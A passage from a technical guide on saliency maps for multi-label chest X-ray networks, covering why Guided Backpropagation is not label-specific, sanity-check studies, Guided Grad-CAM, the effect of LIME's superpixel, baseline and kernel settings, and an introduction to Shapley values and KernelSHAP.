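3. If the software copied a grey X-ray into three colour channels, add up the three values at each pixel, because changing the grey value changes all three.
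4. Rescale the map for display. Pixel values can be negative, since no ReLU lies between the first convolution and the image, so the caption should state whether the map shows signed or absolute values.

Software usually changes the rule by attaching a small function, called a hook, to each ReLU module. A ReLU applied as a plain function call has no module to hook, so negative gradients still pass through it. The DenseNet-121 in the torchvision library has one such ReLU just before its global average pooling. The hooks are worth removing afterwards, because otherwise a later Grad-CAM map of a network with ReLUs in its head will use the guided gradients without any warning.

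### Why one pixel lights up for two labels

Take a layer in which three units are active, meaning that their forward inputs were positive. The incoming gradients are (2, −3, 1) for label A and (−2, 3, 1) for label B. One pixel feeds all three units with weight 1, so its value in each map is the sum of the gradients that get through:

| | Plain gradient | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Label A | 2 − 3 + 1 = 0 | 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 |
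| Label B | −2 + 3 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 3 + 1 = 4 |

The plain gradients correctly show that brightening the pixel slightly would leave A's logit unchanged and raise B's. In the guided maps, the pixel is highlighted for both labels because the rule has removed the −3 that cancelled the evidence for A. The two labels mostly have different gradients at these units, but one unit with a positive gradient is enough to highlight the pixel, and each label has at least one. In a deep network, the rule removes negative gradients at dozens of ReLUs.

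Guided values are also not additive. The gradients of A + B are (0, 0, 2), so a guided map of the summed score has a 2 at this pixel, while the separate maps have 3 and 4, which sum to 7. A guided value is therefore neither a rate of change nor a share of the logit, unlike a cell in a Grad-CAM map from a network with a pooled head.

### The argument that the map redraws the image

Nie and colleagues explain why guided maps look so good. They start with a small network that has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a linear layer, and whose weights are all random. This network has learned nothing, so a map that explained its decisions should look like noise.

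Consider one small patch of the image, written as a list of pixel values $y$. The layer has $N$ filters $w_i$, and $v_i$ is the weight that connects filter $i$ at this position to the label's logit. The patch's contribution to the guided map is

$$m = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(v_i,0)\;\mathbb{1}[w_i\cdot y>0]\;w_i$$

The sum includes only filters that respond to the patch, which are those whose patterns are at least slightly similar to it. Adding these filters reinforces what they share, the patch, and cancels their differences. For instance, if the patch is (1, 0), the filters (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1) all respond, and their sum is (3, 0), the same pattern three times as strong.

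With label weights of 1, −2 and 1, the plain gradient is (0, −3), which looks nothing like the patch. The guided version drops the filter with the negative weight and gives (2, −1), which still leans towards it. Over many filters, the sideways part averages out. If all weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$, the sum approaches

$$m \approx N\,\frac{c^2}{2\pi}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

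The right-hand side does not depend on the label. The label's weights enter only through the average of their positive parts, which is the same for every label. For the plain gradient, the corresponding average is zero, so only noise remains. Because the expression divides by $\lVert y\rVert$, the length of the patch vector, a faint patch appears as strongly in the map as a bright one.

This takes a realistic number of filters. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters of size 3 by 3 by 3 keep the error below 0.1, and in their experiments 64 larger filters were enough to produce a recognisable picture. A fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units did worse because each unit has to match the whole image rather than a small patch. Adding a max-pooling layer made deconvolution reconstruct the image too.

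Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, reach the same result under milder assumptions and extend it to several related methods. They interpret it more favorably, as evidence that the map shows the input information the network uses rather than a score for each pixel. They may be right, but their interpretation doesn't help determine which information belongs to which label when an image has three labels.

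Trained networks are harder to analyse. Nie and colleagues argue that training makes the convolutional layers filter out some patches, such as those without edges, so the map reproduces only part of the image. They then argue that in VGG-16 this filtering is nearly the same for every label, because two randomly chosen units in the first fully connected layer had almost identical histograms of weights. This step is not rigorous, since two units with the same histogram can still have their large weights on different features. The argument also relies on large fully connected layers, which ResNets and DenseNets lack.

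The experiments on trained networks are more convincing than the theory. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, Nie and colleagues used VGG-16 to make maps for two randomly chosen labels and measured the distance between the maps. The average distance was much larger for plain gradients than for Guided Backpropagation. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a fur hat. The plain gradient map for the predicted class changed a lot, while the guided map hardly changed.

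In another experiment, VGG-16 kept its trained convolutional layers but had random weights in its fully connected layers. The guided map stayed almost the same. Randomising the convolutional layers did change the map, and the early layers had the largest effect. So a guided map does depend on what the network has learned, mainly in the layers that all labels share.

### The randomisation tests

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this kind of experiment into general tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. They also randomised each layer on its own, leaving the others trained. In the label test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a fresh network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network can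 only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained network. If a CT scan's map stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map couldn't be explaining the diagnosis.

The networks were Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and smaller ones trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation failed the weight test on every network: its maps did not visibly change even when all the weights were random. Its maps did change in the label test, but they still highlighted most of each digit and would have looked plausible to anyone who didn't know the labels were shuffled. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, and its output closely resembled the guided maps.

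*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) reports the most relevant result for multi-label work. It randomised only the last layer of VGG-16, and the guided map stayed identical. In a typical multi-label network, only the last layer differs between labels, since effusion and cardiomegaly share every convolution before it. A map that doesn't change when that layer is randomised can hardly be label-specific. The paper also compared the map for the correct label with the map for a randomly chosen one, which is a more direct test and needs no random weights.

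Later work found faults in the randomisation tests. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so trained and untrained networks may both highlight it for good reasons. They made images with two objects, such as an espresso beside a baboon, and trained a ResNet-18 to name only the object from one group of classes. The trained network's Guided Backpropagation map highlighted only the espresso, while the map from a random network highlighted both objects, so Guided Backpropagation passes this version of the test.

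Yona and Greenfeld's result fits the finding that the convolutional layers matter. Their network never had to detect the baboon, so its convolutions could learn to filter it out. A multi-label network can't do this, because its convolutions have to preserve the evidence for every label it scores. Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks rather than different labels in one network, so their result doesn't show that guided maps are label-specific.

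Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise how the tests are scored. The tests often measure the similarity of two maps with SSIM (structural similarity index), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch. Two maps of pure noise have almost no pattern in common, so a method that produced only noise would get an excellent score. Plain gradients are noisy, so passing the tests is weaker evidence for them than it looks. The choice of measure also affects Grad-CAM. In Adebayo and colleagues' SSIM results on Inception v3, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation maps were among those that changed least.

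Binder and colleagues also point out that randomising a network's upper layers preserves some of its behaviour. Features that were strongly active below those layers still tend to contribute most to the output, and in a ResNet the skip connections carry signals around a randomised layer, so a faithful map should keep some of its structure. They recommend using the tests only to check whether randomisation changes a map, not to rank methods by how much it does. The identical maps that Sixt and colleagues found are a problem even by this more lenient standard.

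The best evidence for Guided Backpropagation comes from a test in which Binder and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring parts of a photograph with blurred copies. Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients at finding parts whose replacement lowered the network's score. However, ImageNet photographs usually have one main object, and a map of that object's edges will do well whether or not it depends on the label. The test is therefore weak evidence of how the method performs on an X-ray with an effusion, an enlarged heart and a pacemaker.

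### Guided Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues proposed a combination in *Grad-CAM* that is meant to keep the fine detail and restore the dependence on the label. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the Guided Backpropagation map $G^c$:

$$M^c_{xy} = L^c_{xy}\,G^c_{xy}$$

The Grad-CAM paper tested whether people could tell which object a map was made for, using photographs that contained exactly two kinds of object. Crowd workers saw a map made for one of the two and chose which one it depicted. The test used 43 workers and 90 pairs of image and object, with nine answers for each map. The workers chose correctly 44.44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation, 53.33% with deconvolution and 61.23% with Guided Grad-CAM.

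Viewers who guessed would be right 50% of the time. Two identical maps of one photograph would also give 50%, because a viewer who gives the same answer both times is right once. Guided Backpropagation therefore gave viewers no usable information about which object the map was explaining. Guided Grad-CAM did, but viewers scored only about 11 points better than guessing, on photographs of easily recognised everyday objects.

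In a second study, 54 workers compared maps from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet for predictions that both networks got right. They rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2, with positive scores favouring VGG-16. The average score was 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. Guided maps can therefore give some indication of the quality of a network's features, even if they reveal little about a label.

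Selvaraju and colleagues also covered patches of 2,510 photographs, recorded how much the score changed, and computed the rank correlation between those changes and each map. A value of 1 would mean that the map ranks the patches in exactly the same order as covering them does:

| Map | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.168 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |

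All three correlations are low. Multiplying the coarse Grad-CAM map by the guided map raised its correlation with the occlusion test by only 0.007, so Grad-CAM alone agreed with the test almost as well as the combination did.

Multiplying the guided map by the Grad-CAM map limits the detail to the regions Grad-CAM highlights for each label, but where those regions overlap, the detail may be the same for both labels. The pixel in the earlier example had guided values of 3 for label A and 4 for label B. If Grad-CAM gives that location 1 for A and 0 for B, the products are 3 and 0, and the map for B is correctly dark there. If the two findings overlap and Grad-CAM gives 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, both products are 2.4.

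Guided Grad-CAM also inherits Grad-CAM's errors. Draelos and Carin found that the averaging step in Grad-CAM can highlight places that didn't raise the score. Guided Grad-CAM fills those places with crisp anatomy, which looks more convincing than the original blurry highlight. Using HiResCAM as the coarse map would avoid this error in networks its guarantee covers, but the fine detail would still come from Guided Backpropagation. Guided Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation both failed Adebayo and colleagues' weight test, although Grad-CAM passed.

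### Fine detail in medical images

Sharp detail would be most useful for thin or small findings, such as a fracture line, a catheter or the edge of a collapsed lung. The best-documented multi-label test involved a very different kind of finding, pneumonia. In *Exploration of Interpretability Techniques for Deep COVID-19 Classification Using Chest X-ray Images*, Chatterjee, Saad and colleagues (2024) trained five networks on chest X-rays with hierarchical labels, so an image labelled COVID-19 is also labelled viral pneumonia and pneumonia. They then compared several kinds of map with areas that medical experts had marked as affected.

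Guided Backpropagation generally highlighted normal bronchovascular markings, the branching shadows of airways and blood vessels, and missed the affected areas. This fits the image-recovery argument, since vessels have clear edges and the hazy opacities of COVID-19 don't. But plain gradient maps had the same problem, so the guided rule can't be the whole explanation. Covering parts of the image with a grey square and recording the change in score located the affected areas best. The study didn't include Grad-CAM, and the maps were judged by inspecting example cases, without counting hits and misses.

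The nested labels also make it hard to say how much the maps should have differed. Chatterjee and colleagues covered parts of one X-ray and found that DenseNet-161 relied on different areas for COVID-19 than for the two pneumonia labels, while Inception v3 relied on similar areas for all three. Matching maps for two labels can therefore be correct for one network and wrong for another, and only a method whose output depends on the label can distinguish these cases.

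A guided map is easier to justify as a picture of the edges and textures that pass through a network's shared layers, so one per image is usually enough, with a caption that doesn't name a label. If Grad-CAM highlights a cell that contains both a rib and a catheter, the guided map can show which outlines the network still carries there. It doesn't show whether the catheter raised the effusion score, but the person making the map can test that by hiding the catheter and running the network again.

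## Making a LIME map by hiding regions of the image

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) hides regions of an image in many random combinations, runs the network on each altered copy, and uses the scores to estimate how much each region matters. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any classifier, so it needs only the scores, not gradients. Unlike a gradient, it measures the effect of removing whole regions. The drawback is that the map depends on what fills the hidden regions and on several other settings.

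### The steps

To make a map for one label:

1. Cut the image into $d$ superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Make $n$ altered copies. In each copy, hide every superpixel with probability 1/2 by replacing its pixels with a baseline, such as black or the patch's mean colour.
3. Run the copies through the network and record the label's logit $f(x_i)$ for each copy $x_i$.
4. Give each copy a closeness weight $\pi_i$, which is 1 for the unaltered image and falls as more regions disappear.
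5. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from which regions are visible. With $z_{ij}=1$ if region $j$ is visible in copy $i$ and 0 if not, the fit minimises

$$\sum_i \pi_i\Big(f(x_i)-\beta_0-\sum_j\beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_j\beta_j^2$$

6. Colour each superpixel by its coefficient $\beta_j$.

The last term in step 5 is the ridge penalty, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted a model that uses only a few regions, so they first selected a fixed number of superpixels (ten in their photographs) and then fitted only those. By default, the standard LIME package fits all regions and displays the five with the largest positive coefficients. This display leaves out evidence against the label, as the final ReLU does in Grad-CAM.

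The first four steps run only once for all labels, because the network returns all its logits in one pass. With 14 labels, only the small regression in step 5 has to run 14 times, using the same 1,000 copies. By default, the LIME package explains the five labels with the highest scores, even if the user requests others, so a finding that the network missed may get no map. Setting `top_labels` to `None` and listing the labels avoids this. The package is designed for probabilities, but a user can supply a function that returns logits.

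Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME maps help people notice a shortcut. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing the maps, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing them, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group took a second look without maps, but the change is large enough that the maps probably caused most of it.

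### An example with two regions

Suppose an X-ray has two regions, one with fluid and one with a catheter. The effusion logits and the closeness weights of the four possible copies are:

| Visible regions | Effusion logit | Weight | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2 | 0.1 | −2.67 |
| Fluid only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| Catheter only | −1 | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1.93 |

Revealing the fluid adds 2 to the logit when the catheter is hidden and 3 when it is visible. Revealing the catheter adds 1 when the fluid is hidden and 2 when it is visible. A linear model has only one coefficient per region, so it can't match both effects of either region. Without the ridge penalty, the fit gives 2.8 for the fluid and 1.8 for the catheter, with a constant of −2.67.

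The coefficients sum to 4.6, although the logit rose by only 4. The linear model's error is largest on the copy with both regions hidden, because that copy has the smallest weight, and this error carries over into the sum. It would therefore be wrong to report that the fluid accounts for 2.8 of the 4 points. The problem doesn't show up in the usual measure of fit, the weighted $R^2$, which is the share of the variation in the logits that the linear model explains and is 0.98 here.

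The same four copies can also be used to explain the support devices label. If its logits are −3, −3, 1 and 1 in the order of the table, the fit gives 0 for the fluid and 4 for the catheter. This fit is exact because the catheter adds 4 whether or not the fluid is visible. If the two labels' fits use the same copies and weights and include all regions, the LIME map for the sum of their logits is the sum of their maps. This is not true of Guided Backpropagation.

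### The closeness weights

Different weights would have given different coefficients:

| Weighting | Fluid | Catheter | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| All copies equal | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Almost no weight on the copy with both hidden | 3 | 2 | 5 |

If LIME weights all the perturbed images equally, each region's coefficient is its effect averaged over the combinations of other regions that may be hidden. With two regions, these coefficients happen to equal the Shapley values that SHAP estimates. If nearly all the weight goes to images close to the original, each coefficient instead measures the effect of hiding that region alone.

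The kernel width $\nu$ sets where LIME falls between these extremes. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, show that the package's default weight depends only on the fraction $t$ of superpixels that are hidden:

$$\pi(t)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

At the default width of 0.25, a copy with 10% of its regions hidden has a weight of 0.98, and one with half of them hidden has a weight of 0.50. With 60 superpixels, about 99% of copies have between 20 and 40 regions hidden, with weights from 0.76 to 0.24, and copies with only two or three hidden regions practically never occur. The weights therefore do rather little to keep the explanation close to the original image. The coefficients mostly describe how the network behaves on an X-ray with half its area covered, which is unlike any of its training images.

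Narrowing the kernel to fix this causes another problem. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) analyses a different weight formula, in which the weight falls much faster as more regions are hidden. With 20 regions and a width of 0.25, hiding half of them gives a weight of about $10^{-70}$, and hiding just one gives about $10^{-7}$. The ridge penalty then dominates the fit and pushes all the coefficients towards zero, so the ranking of regions is mostly noise. With the package's default weights and 1,000 copies, the penalty shrinks a coefficient by only about 1%. Switching the package's distance setting from cosine to Euclidean without widening the kernel would cause the same problem.

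Tan and colleagues' remedy is to favour copies close to the original image when sampling. Each region stays visible with a probability above 1/2, and every copy counts equally. As the number of copies grows, this converges to the same result as weighting them afterwards, but it needs far fewer copies. On photographs, their versions of LIME gave stable maps with 200 to 400 copies, while ordinary LIME with the narrow kernel was still unstable with 2,000.

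Researchers have not agreed on how to choose the kernel width. *OptiLIME* (2020) found in a small non-image example that a wider kernel made explanations more stable but made the linear model fit less well. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) gives a mathematical reason for part of this trade-off. Among methods that average a region's effect using weights that depend only on how many regions are visible, equal weighting is the least sensitive to disturbances in the scores, and removing one region at a time is among the most sensitive. *BayLIME* (2020) warns that changing the kernel can reverse an explanation, so a published map should include the kernel width and distance measure.

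### Cutting up a radiograph

LIME gives each superpixel a single coefficient, so its map cannot show differences within a superpixel. The package's default segmentation algorithm, Quickshift, groups pixels that are close in both colour and position. This suits a photograph of a dog on grass, but a chest X-ray has no colour, and its shadows overlap. The upper edge of an effusion may fade into the lung while a rib crosses it with a sharp border. Superpixels are then likely to follow the rib and mix fluid with normal lung.

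*LIMEcraft* (2021) reports from work with medical images that LIME favours sharp boundaries between superpixels, and that noise can change the size of the superpixels and therefore the area that LIME highlights. LIMEcraft lets the user draw regions by hand instead. The user can then test a specific question, such as whether a catheter affects the prediction, but the result covers only the regions they thought to draw.

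Another option is to change the superpixel algorithm. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) compared several on biological images and found that all the alternatives suited LIME better than Quickshift. Compact watershed, which makes small, even patches, was the best, but according to the paper it would probably do worse on large, uneven features.

In the most relevant test, *Evaluating the quality of visual explanations on chest X-ray images*, Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar (2024) trained an Inception v3 network on CheXpert, leaving out images with uncertain labels. The network's AUC ranged from 0.77 for atelectasis to 0.95 for pneumothorax. They then made LIME maps for images from VinDr-CXR, a second collection in which radiologists had drawn boxes around the findings.

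They compared Quickshift with SLIC, which clusters pixels by colour and position into patches of roughly equal size, and Felzenszwalb's method, which merges neighbouring pixels into patches of very uneven size. They tried each with its default settings and with settings tuned on 50 images, using 3,000 altered copies per map instead of the usual 1,000. The final comparison covered 2,000 images and the network's three highest-scoring labels. They averaged the results of displaying one, two and four superpixels.

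The measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats the highlighted area and the radiologists' boxes as two probability distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they are as different as possible. Lower is therefore better:

| Segmentation | First label | Second label | Third label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIC, tuned | 0.558 | 0.562 | 0.603 |
| Felzenszwalb, tuned | 0.559 | 0.565 | 0.607 |
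| Felzenszwalb, default | 0.565 | 0.568 | 0.608 |
| SLIC, default | 0.576 | 0.582 | 0.612 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.607 | 0.615 | 0.624 |
| Quickshift, default | 0.619 | 0.629 | 0.635 |

Replacing Quickshift helped more than tuning it. For the first label, tuning Quickshift lowered the divergence by 0.012, while switching to Felzenszwalb's method with default settings lowered it by 0.054. After tuning, SLIC was set to produce about 50 patches, smooth the image heavily and make the patches squarer. These patches must be close to a plain grid, which suggests that the faint edges in an X-ray do little to help LIME.

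Even the best maps matched the boxes poorly. In the study's examples, a map with a divergence of 0.560 had an IoU of 0.099, and one with a divergence of 0.616 had an IoU of 0.036. Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar conclude that maps get worse as the network becomes less confident. Divergence rises from the first label to the third, which fits this conclusion, although they describe the values as decreasing.

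The measure is doubtful. Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar chose it over IoU because they wanted to give credit for near misses, but the plain formula gives the maximum value to any two areas that don't overlap, however close they are. They report 0.693, 0.734 and 0.806 for three maps with no overlap, so their calculation must have differed from that formula. The ranking of the algorithms is still useful, especially as Quickshift also came last in the biological study, but the small gap between tuned SLIC and Felzenszwalb's method isn't a good reason to choose one over the other.

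The study also measures localisation rather than faithfulness, so the best-scoring settings may be ones that hide a shortcut.

### How many superpixels

Fifty equal superpixels give LIME about the same resolution as a 7 by 7 Grad-CAM grid. Smaller superpixels can outline a nodule more closely, but they also split larger findings. Garreau and Mardaoui analyze how this splitting affects the coefficients.

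They studied a simple detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies in one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1 and all others get 0. If it is spread over $p$ superpixels, then with a wide kernel and a black baseline each one gets about

$$\beta_j\approx\frac{1}{2^{\,p-1}}$$

If a shape is split across two superpixels, each gets a coefficient of 0.5, and if it is split across four, each gets 0.125, because a superpixel makes a difference only when all the others are visible. The coefficients drop to 0.5 even if only a sliver of the shape falls into the second superpixel. Runs of LIME with 1,000 copies of a handwritten digit agreed with the formula. The four coefficients add up to only 0.5, so a large effusion split across many superpixels can look less important than a small device that fits into one.

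Redundant evidence has the same effect. Suppose the detector outputs 1 if at least one of $p$ regions is visible. A region then matters only when all the others are hidden, and with equal sample weights its coefficient is again $1/2^{p-1}$. If a patient has fluid on both sides, the effusion score could be high while both regions are fairly weak on the map.

This matters most for shortcuts that are spread over the image. Zech and colleagues' network for identifying hospitals could recognize an NIH image from most of its grid cells individually. If LIME hid half the cells at random, almost every copy would still show many of these cells, so the score would hardly change and every region would get a coefficient near zero. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a related limit, which is that hiding regions can't explain why a model labels all sepia photographs as retro. A pale LIME map with a high score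 is therefore a reason to suspect that the evidence is repeated across the image or is a property of the whole image. Hiding large areas together, such as everything outside the lungs, is a better test.

Using very few superpixels avoids the splitting but mixes unrelated structures. If a nodule shares a superpixel with a rib and a wire, the superpixel's coefficient can't show which of them raised the score. It makes sense to match the superpixel size to the finding, with larger superpixels for cardiomegaly than for a nodule. Labels that share one batch of copies also share its superpixels, so a second batch with a different superpixel size may be needed.

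### What to put in place of a hidden region

By default, the package fills each hidden superpixel with that superpixel's mean colour. Users can choose one fixed colour instead with `hide_color`, which the package's documentation describes only as "TODO".

The default can fail badly on uniform regions. For a network that simply adds up weighted pixel values, Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the coefficient of superpixel $j$ is

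$$\beta_j=\sum_{u\,\in\,j} w_u\,(x_u-r_u)$$

where $x_u$ is the value of pixel $u$, $r_u$ its replacement and $w_u$ its weight. Take four pixels with values 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, all with a weight of 1. Against black, the coefficient is 3.2. Against their mean of 0.8, it is exactly 0, although the brightness of these pixels raises the score. A dense effusion is an even white area, so filling it with its own mean leaves it almost unchanged, and LIME may miss it for the same reason.

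Chaves, in *A comparison of methods for generation of perturbed samples for LIME*, searched photographs for such failures and found 12 clear cases. In one, a tarantula filled a single dark superpixel. Replacing it with its mean colour left a dark, spider-shaped patch, and "tarantula" stayed among the network's top five predictions. Filling the patch with the average colour of the neighbouring superpixels removed the spider shape, and "tarantula" dropped out of the top five. This baseline improved the map in 10 of the 12 cases, and a typical colour from the superpixels along the image's border improved it in 11. Because Chaves selected the images for their failures, these results don't measure how often maps need this repair.

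The border colour is a poor guide for X-rays, where the border may be black while the finding lies between lung and abdomen. Every simple baseline can also look like something medical, since air appears dark and fluid or dense tissue appears light:

| Baseline | What a hidden patch can resemble | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Air | A pneumothorax barely changes when hidden |
| Mid-grey | A hazy opacity | Hiding normal lung adds a false finding |
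| The patch's own mean | The same patch without texture | An even effusion stays visible |
| A blurred copy | The same patch without sharp edges | A large, hazy finding stays visible |

Suppose that covering a patch of normal lung with grey raises the lung opacity logit from −1 to 1. LIME then gives the patch a coefficient of roughly −2. This measures how much the grey raised the logit by resembling an opacity, but a reader could mistake it for strong evidence against an opacity. Covering the same patch with black might give a coefficient near zero, because normal lung is already dark.

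Patches also add straight or jagged edges that no X-ray has. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) calls the greyed-out copies unrealistic and proposes LIME-G, which fills the hidden regions using a generative model. On an X-ray, whether that model filled the gap with healthy or diseased lung would depend on its training images, so the explanation would depend on them too.

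No baseline is right for all 14 CheXpert labels. Black is reasonable for an effusion but poor for a pneumothorax, and the reverse is true of light grey. Labels that need different baselines can't share the same batch of copies, which limits the computation saved by sharing. Running two batches with different baselines takes twice the computation, but a region that stands out in both is less likely to do so because of the fill. It also helps to check what shade a fill value represents after preprocessing, because 0 is mid-grey, not black, in images already centred on their average brightness.

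### How many copies

Each coefficient is an estimate from random copies. With equal weights, its standard error is about $2s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the part of the logit that the linear model doesn't explain. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many copies. If $s$ is 1, the error is 0.063 with 1,000 copies and 0.037 with 3,000. A true coefficient of 0.05 would be too small to distinguish from noise with 1,000 copies, which is the package's default and the number Alam and colleagues used for their chest X-ray maps.

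Finer superpixels make this harder, because each one usually has a smaller effect. Garreau and Mardaoui prove an upper bound on the number of copies needed. The bound grows as the seventh power of the number of superpixels, so doubling the superpixels multiplies it by 128. It is far too high to use as a setting, but it is a reason not to use the default number of copies with several hundred superpixels.

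If a network's gradients are accessible, integrated gradients can serve as a cross-check on LIME that takes less computation. Garreau and Mardaoui show that LIME coefficients for smooth models resemble the sum of integrated gradients over each superpixel. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the image and multiply that average by the difference between the image and the baseline, which took 20 gradient computations per image in their tests. On 1,000 photographs with DenseNet-121, they compared the top five superpixels from each method. The number of superpixels in both lists divided by the number in at least one averaged 0.42, against about 0.05 for a random choice. This overlap is too low for one method to replace the other.

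Repeating LIME with a new random seed shows how much of a map is sampling noise, as long as the superpixels stay fixed while the copies change. The package also picks a random seed for the segmentation unless the user sets one, so the superpixels can differ between runs too. Using more copies reduces only the sampling noise, so a map that is stable over ten runs can still be wrong because every run used the same misleading baseline.

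## Making a SHAP map and choosing among its variants

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) takes the difference between a label's score on the full image and its score on a fully hidden one, and divides it among regions or pixels. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the dividing rule from game theory, where it is used to split a profit among the people who earned it together. Applying the rule exactly takes far too many network runs for most images, so nearly every SHAP map is an approximation. The approximations differ enough that results reported as "SHAP" in two papers can come from quite different calculations.

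### The Shapley value

Hide every region, then reveal them one at a time in some order and note how much each one changes the logit. A region's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. With $d$ regions, and $v(S)$ for the logit when only the regions in set $S$ are visible, the value of region $j$ is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\,\not\ni\,j}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big)$$

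The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in $S$ come before $j$.

The X-ray from the LIME example has only two regions, so there are two orders. Its effusion logit is −2 with both regions hidden, 0 with only the fluid visible, −1 with only the catheter visible, and 2 with both:

| Order | Fluid adds | Catheter adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid first | 2 | 2 |
| Catheter first | 3 | 1 |
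| Average | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The values sum to 4, the whole rise from −2 to 2. They always sum to the total change, because the steps in each order add up to it and so do their averages. LIME's coefficients for the same X-ray, 2.8 and 1.8, added up to 4.6.

Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy and list two others. Missingness means a feature absent from the image gets a value of zero. Consistency means a region's value doesn't fall if the network changes so that the region's effect grows or stays the same in every combination. They argue that only Shapley values have all three properties. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) corrects parts of their proof and states the result with an explicit symmetry condition, which roughly means that interchangeable regions get equal values.

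These properties make the division fair, but averaging can still hide how one feature's effect depends on the others. In one of Lundberg and Lee's examples, a sickness score is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both, each symptom adds 5 when it comes first and subtracts 3 when it comes second, so each gets an average value of 1. A reader couldn't tell from these two values that curing the cough would raise the score to 5.

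Shapley values handle spread-out or repeated evidence better than LIME does. Whether a detector needs all of $p$ regions or any one of them, each region gets a Shapley value of $1/p$ instead of LIME's $1/2^{p-1}$. With four regions, that is 0.25 against 0.125. If the hospital network needed any one of its 36 or so telltale grid cells, each cell would get a Shapley value of about 0.028 and a LIME coefficient of almost zero. The SHAP map would still be pale, but its values would sum to the correct total of 1.

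### A separate sum for each label

Suppose the support devices logit is −3 with both regions hidden, −3 with only the fluid visible, 2 with only the catheter visible, and 2 with both visible. (The two logits with the catheter visible are one point higher than in the LIME example so that the two labels have different totals.) Whichever region is revealed first, the fluid adds 0 and the catheter adds 5, so those are their SHAP values. They sum to the rise in the support devices logit from −3 to 2.

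The effusion total of 4 and the device total of 5 are separate. A region can have high values for several labels at once because its values don't have to add up to a fixed total across labels. The catheter's 1.5 for effusion means that its pixels raised the effusion logit, and it doesn't reduce the catheter's 5 for devices. It also doesn't mean that the network first recognised a device and then inferred an effusion from it.

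Shapley values are linear, meaning that the values for the sum of two models are the sums of the two models' values (*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, 2026). This helps when averaging several networks, because the map for their mean logit is the mean of their maps if they all use the same regions and baseline.

The SHAP values also add up to the change in output only on the scale that was explained. On the probability scale, the fluid gets 0.496 and the catheter 0.265, which add up to the rise from 0.12 to 0.88. This makes the fluid 1.87 times as important as the catheter, instead of 1.67 times. By default, the hierarchical explainer in the SHAP software package explains whatever number the model function returns, so a network with a built-in sigmoid gets values on the probability scale.

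### KernelSHAP: the same copies as LIME, with other weights

An exact calculation needs the logit for every subset of visible regions, and each extra superpixel doubles the number of subsets. At 1,000 images a second, the cost would be:

| Superpixels | Subsets | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 17 minutes |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 12 days |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 36,000 years |

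For the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, the number of subsets has 15,105 digits.

KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample of subsets. It hides regions, records the logits and fits a linear model, as LIME does, but it drops the ridge penalty and changes the weights. Lundberg and Lee prove that with all subsets included, the coefficients equal the Shapley values if a copy with $s$ of its $d$ regions visible has the weight

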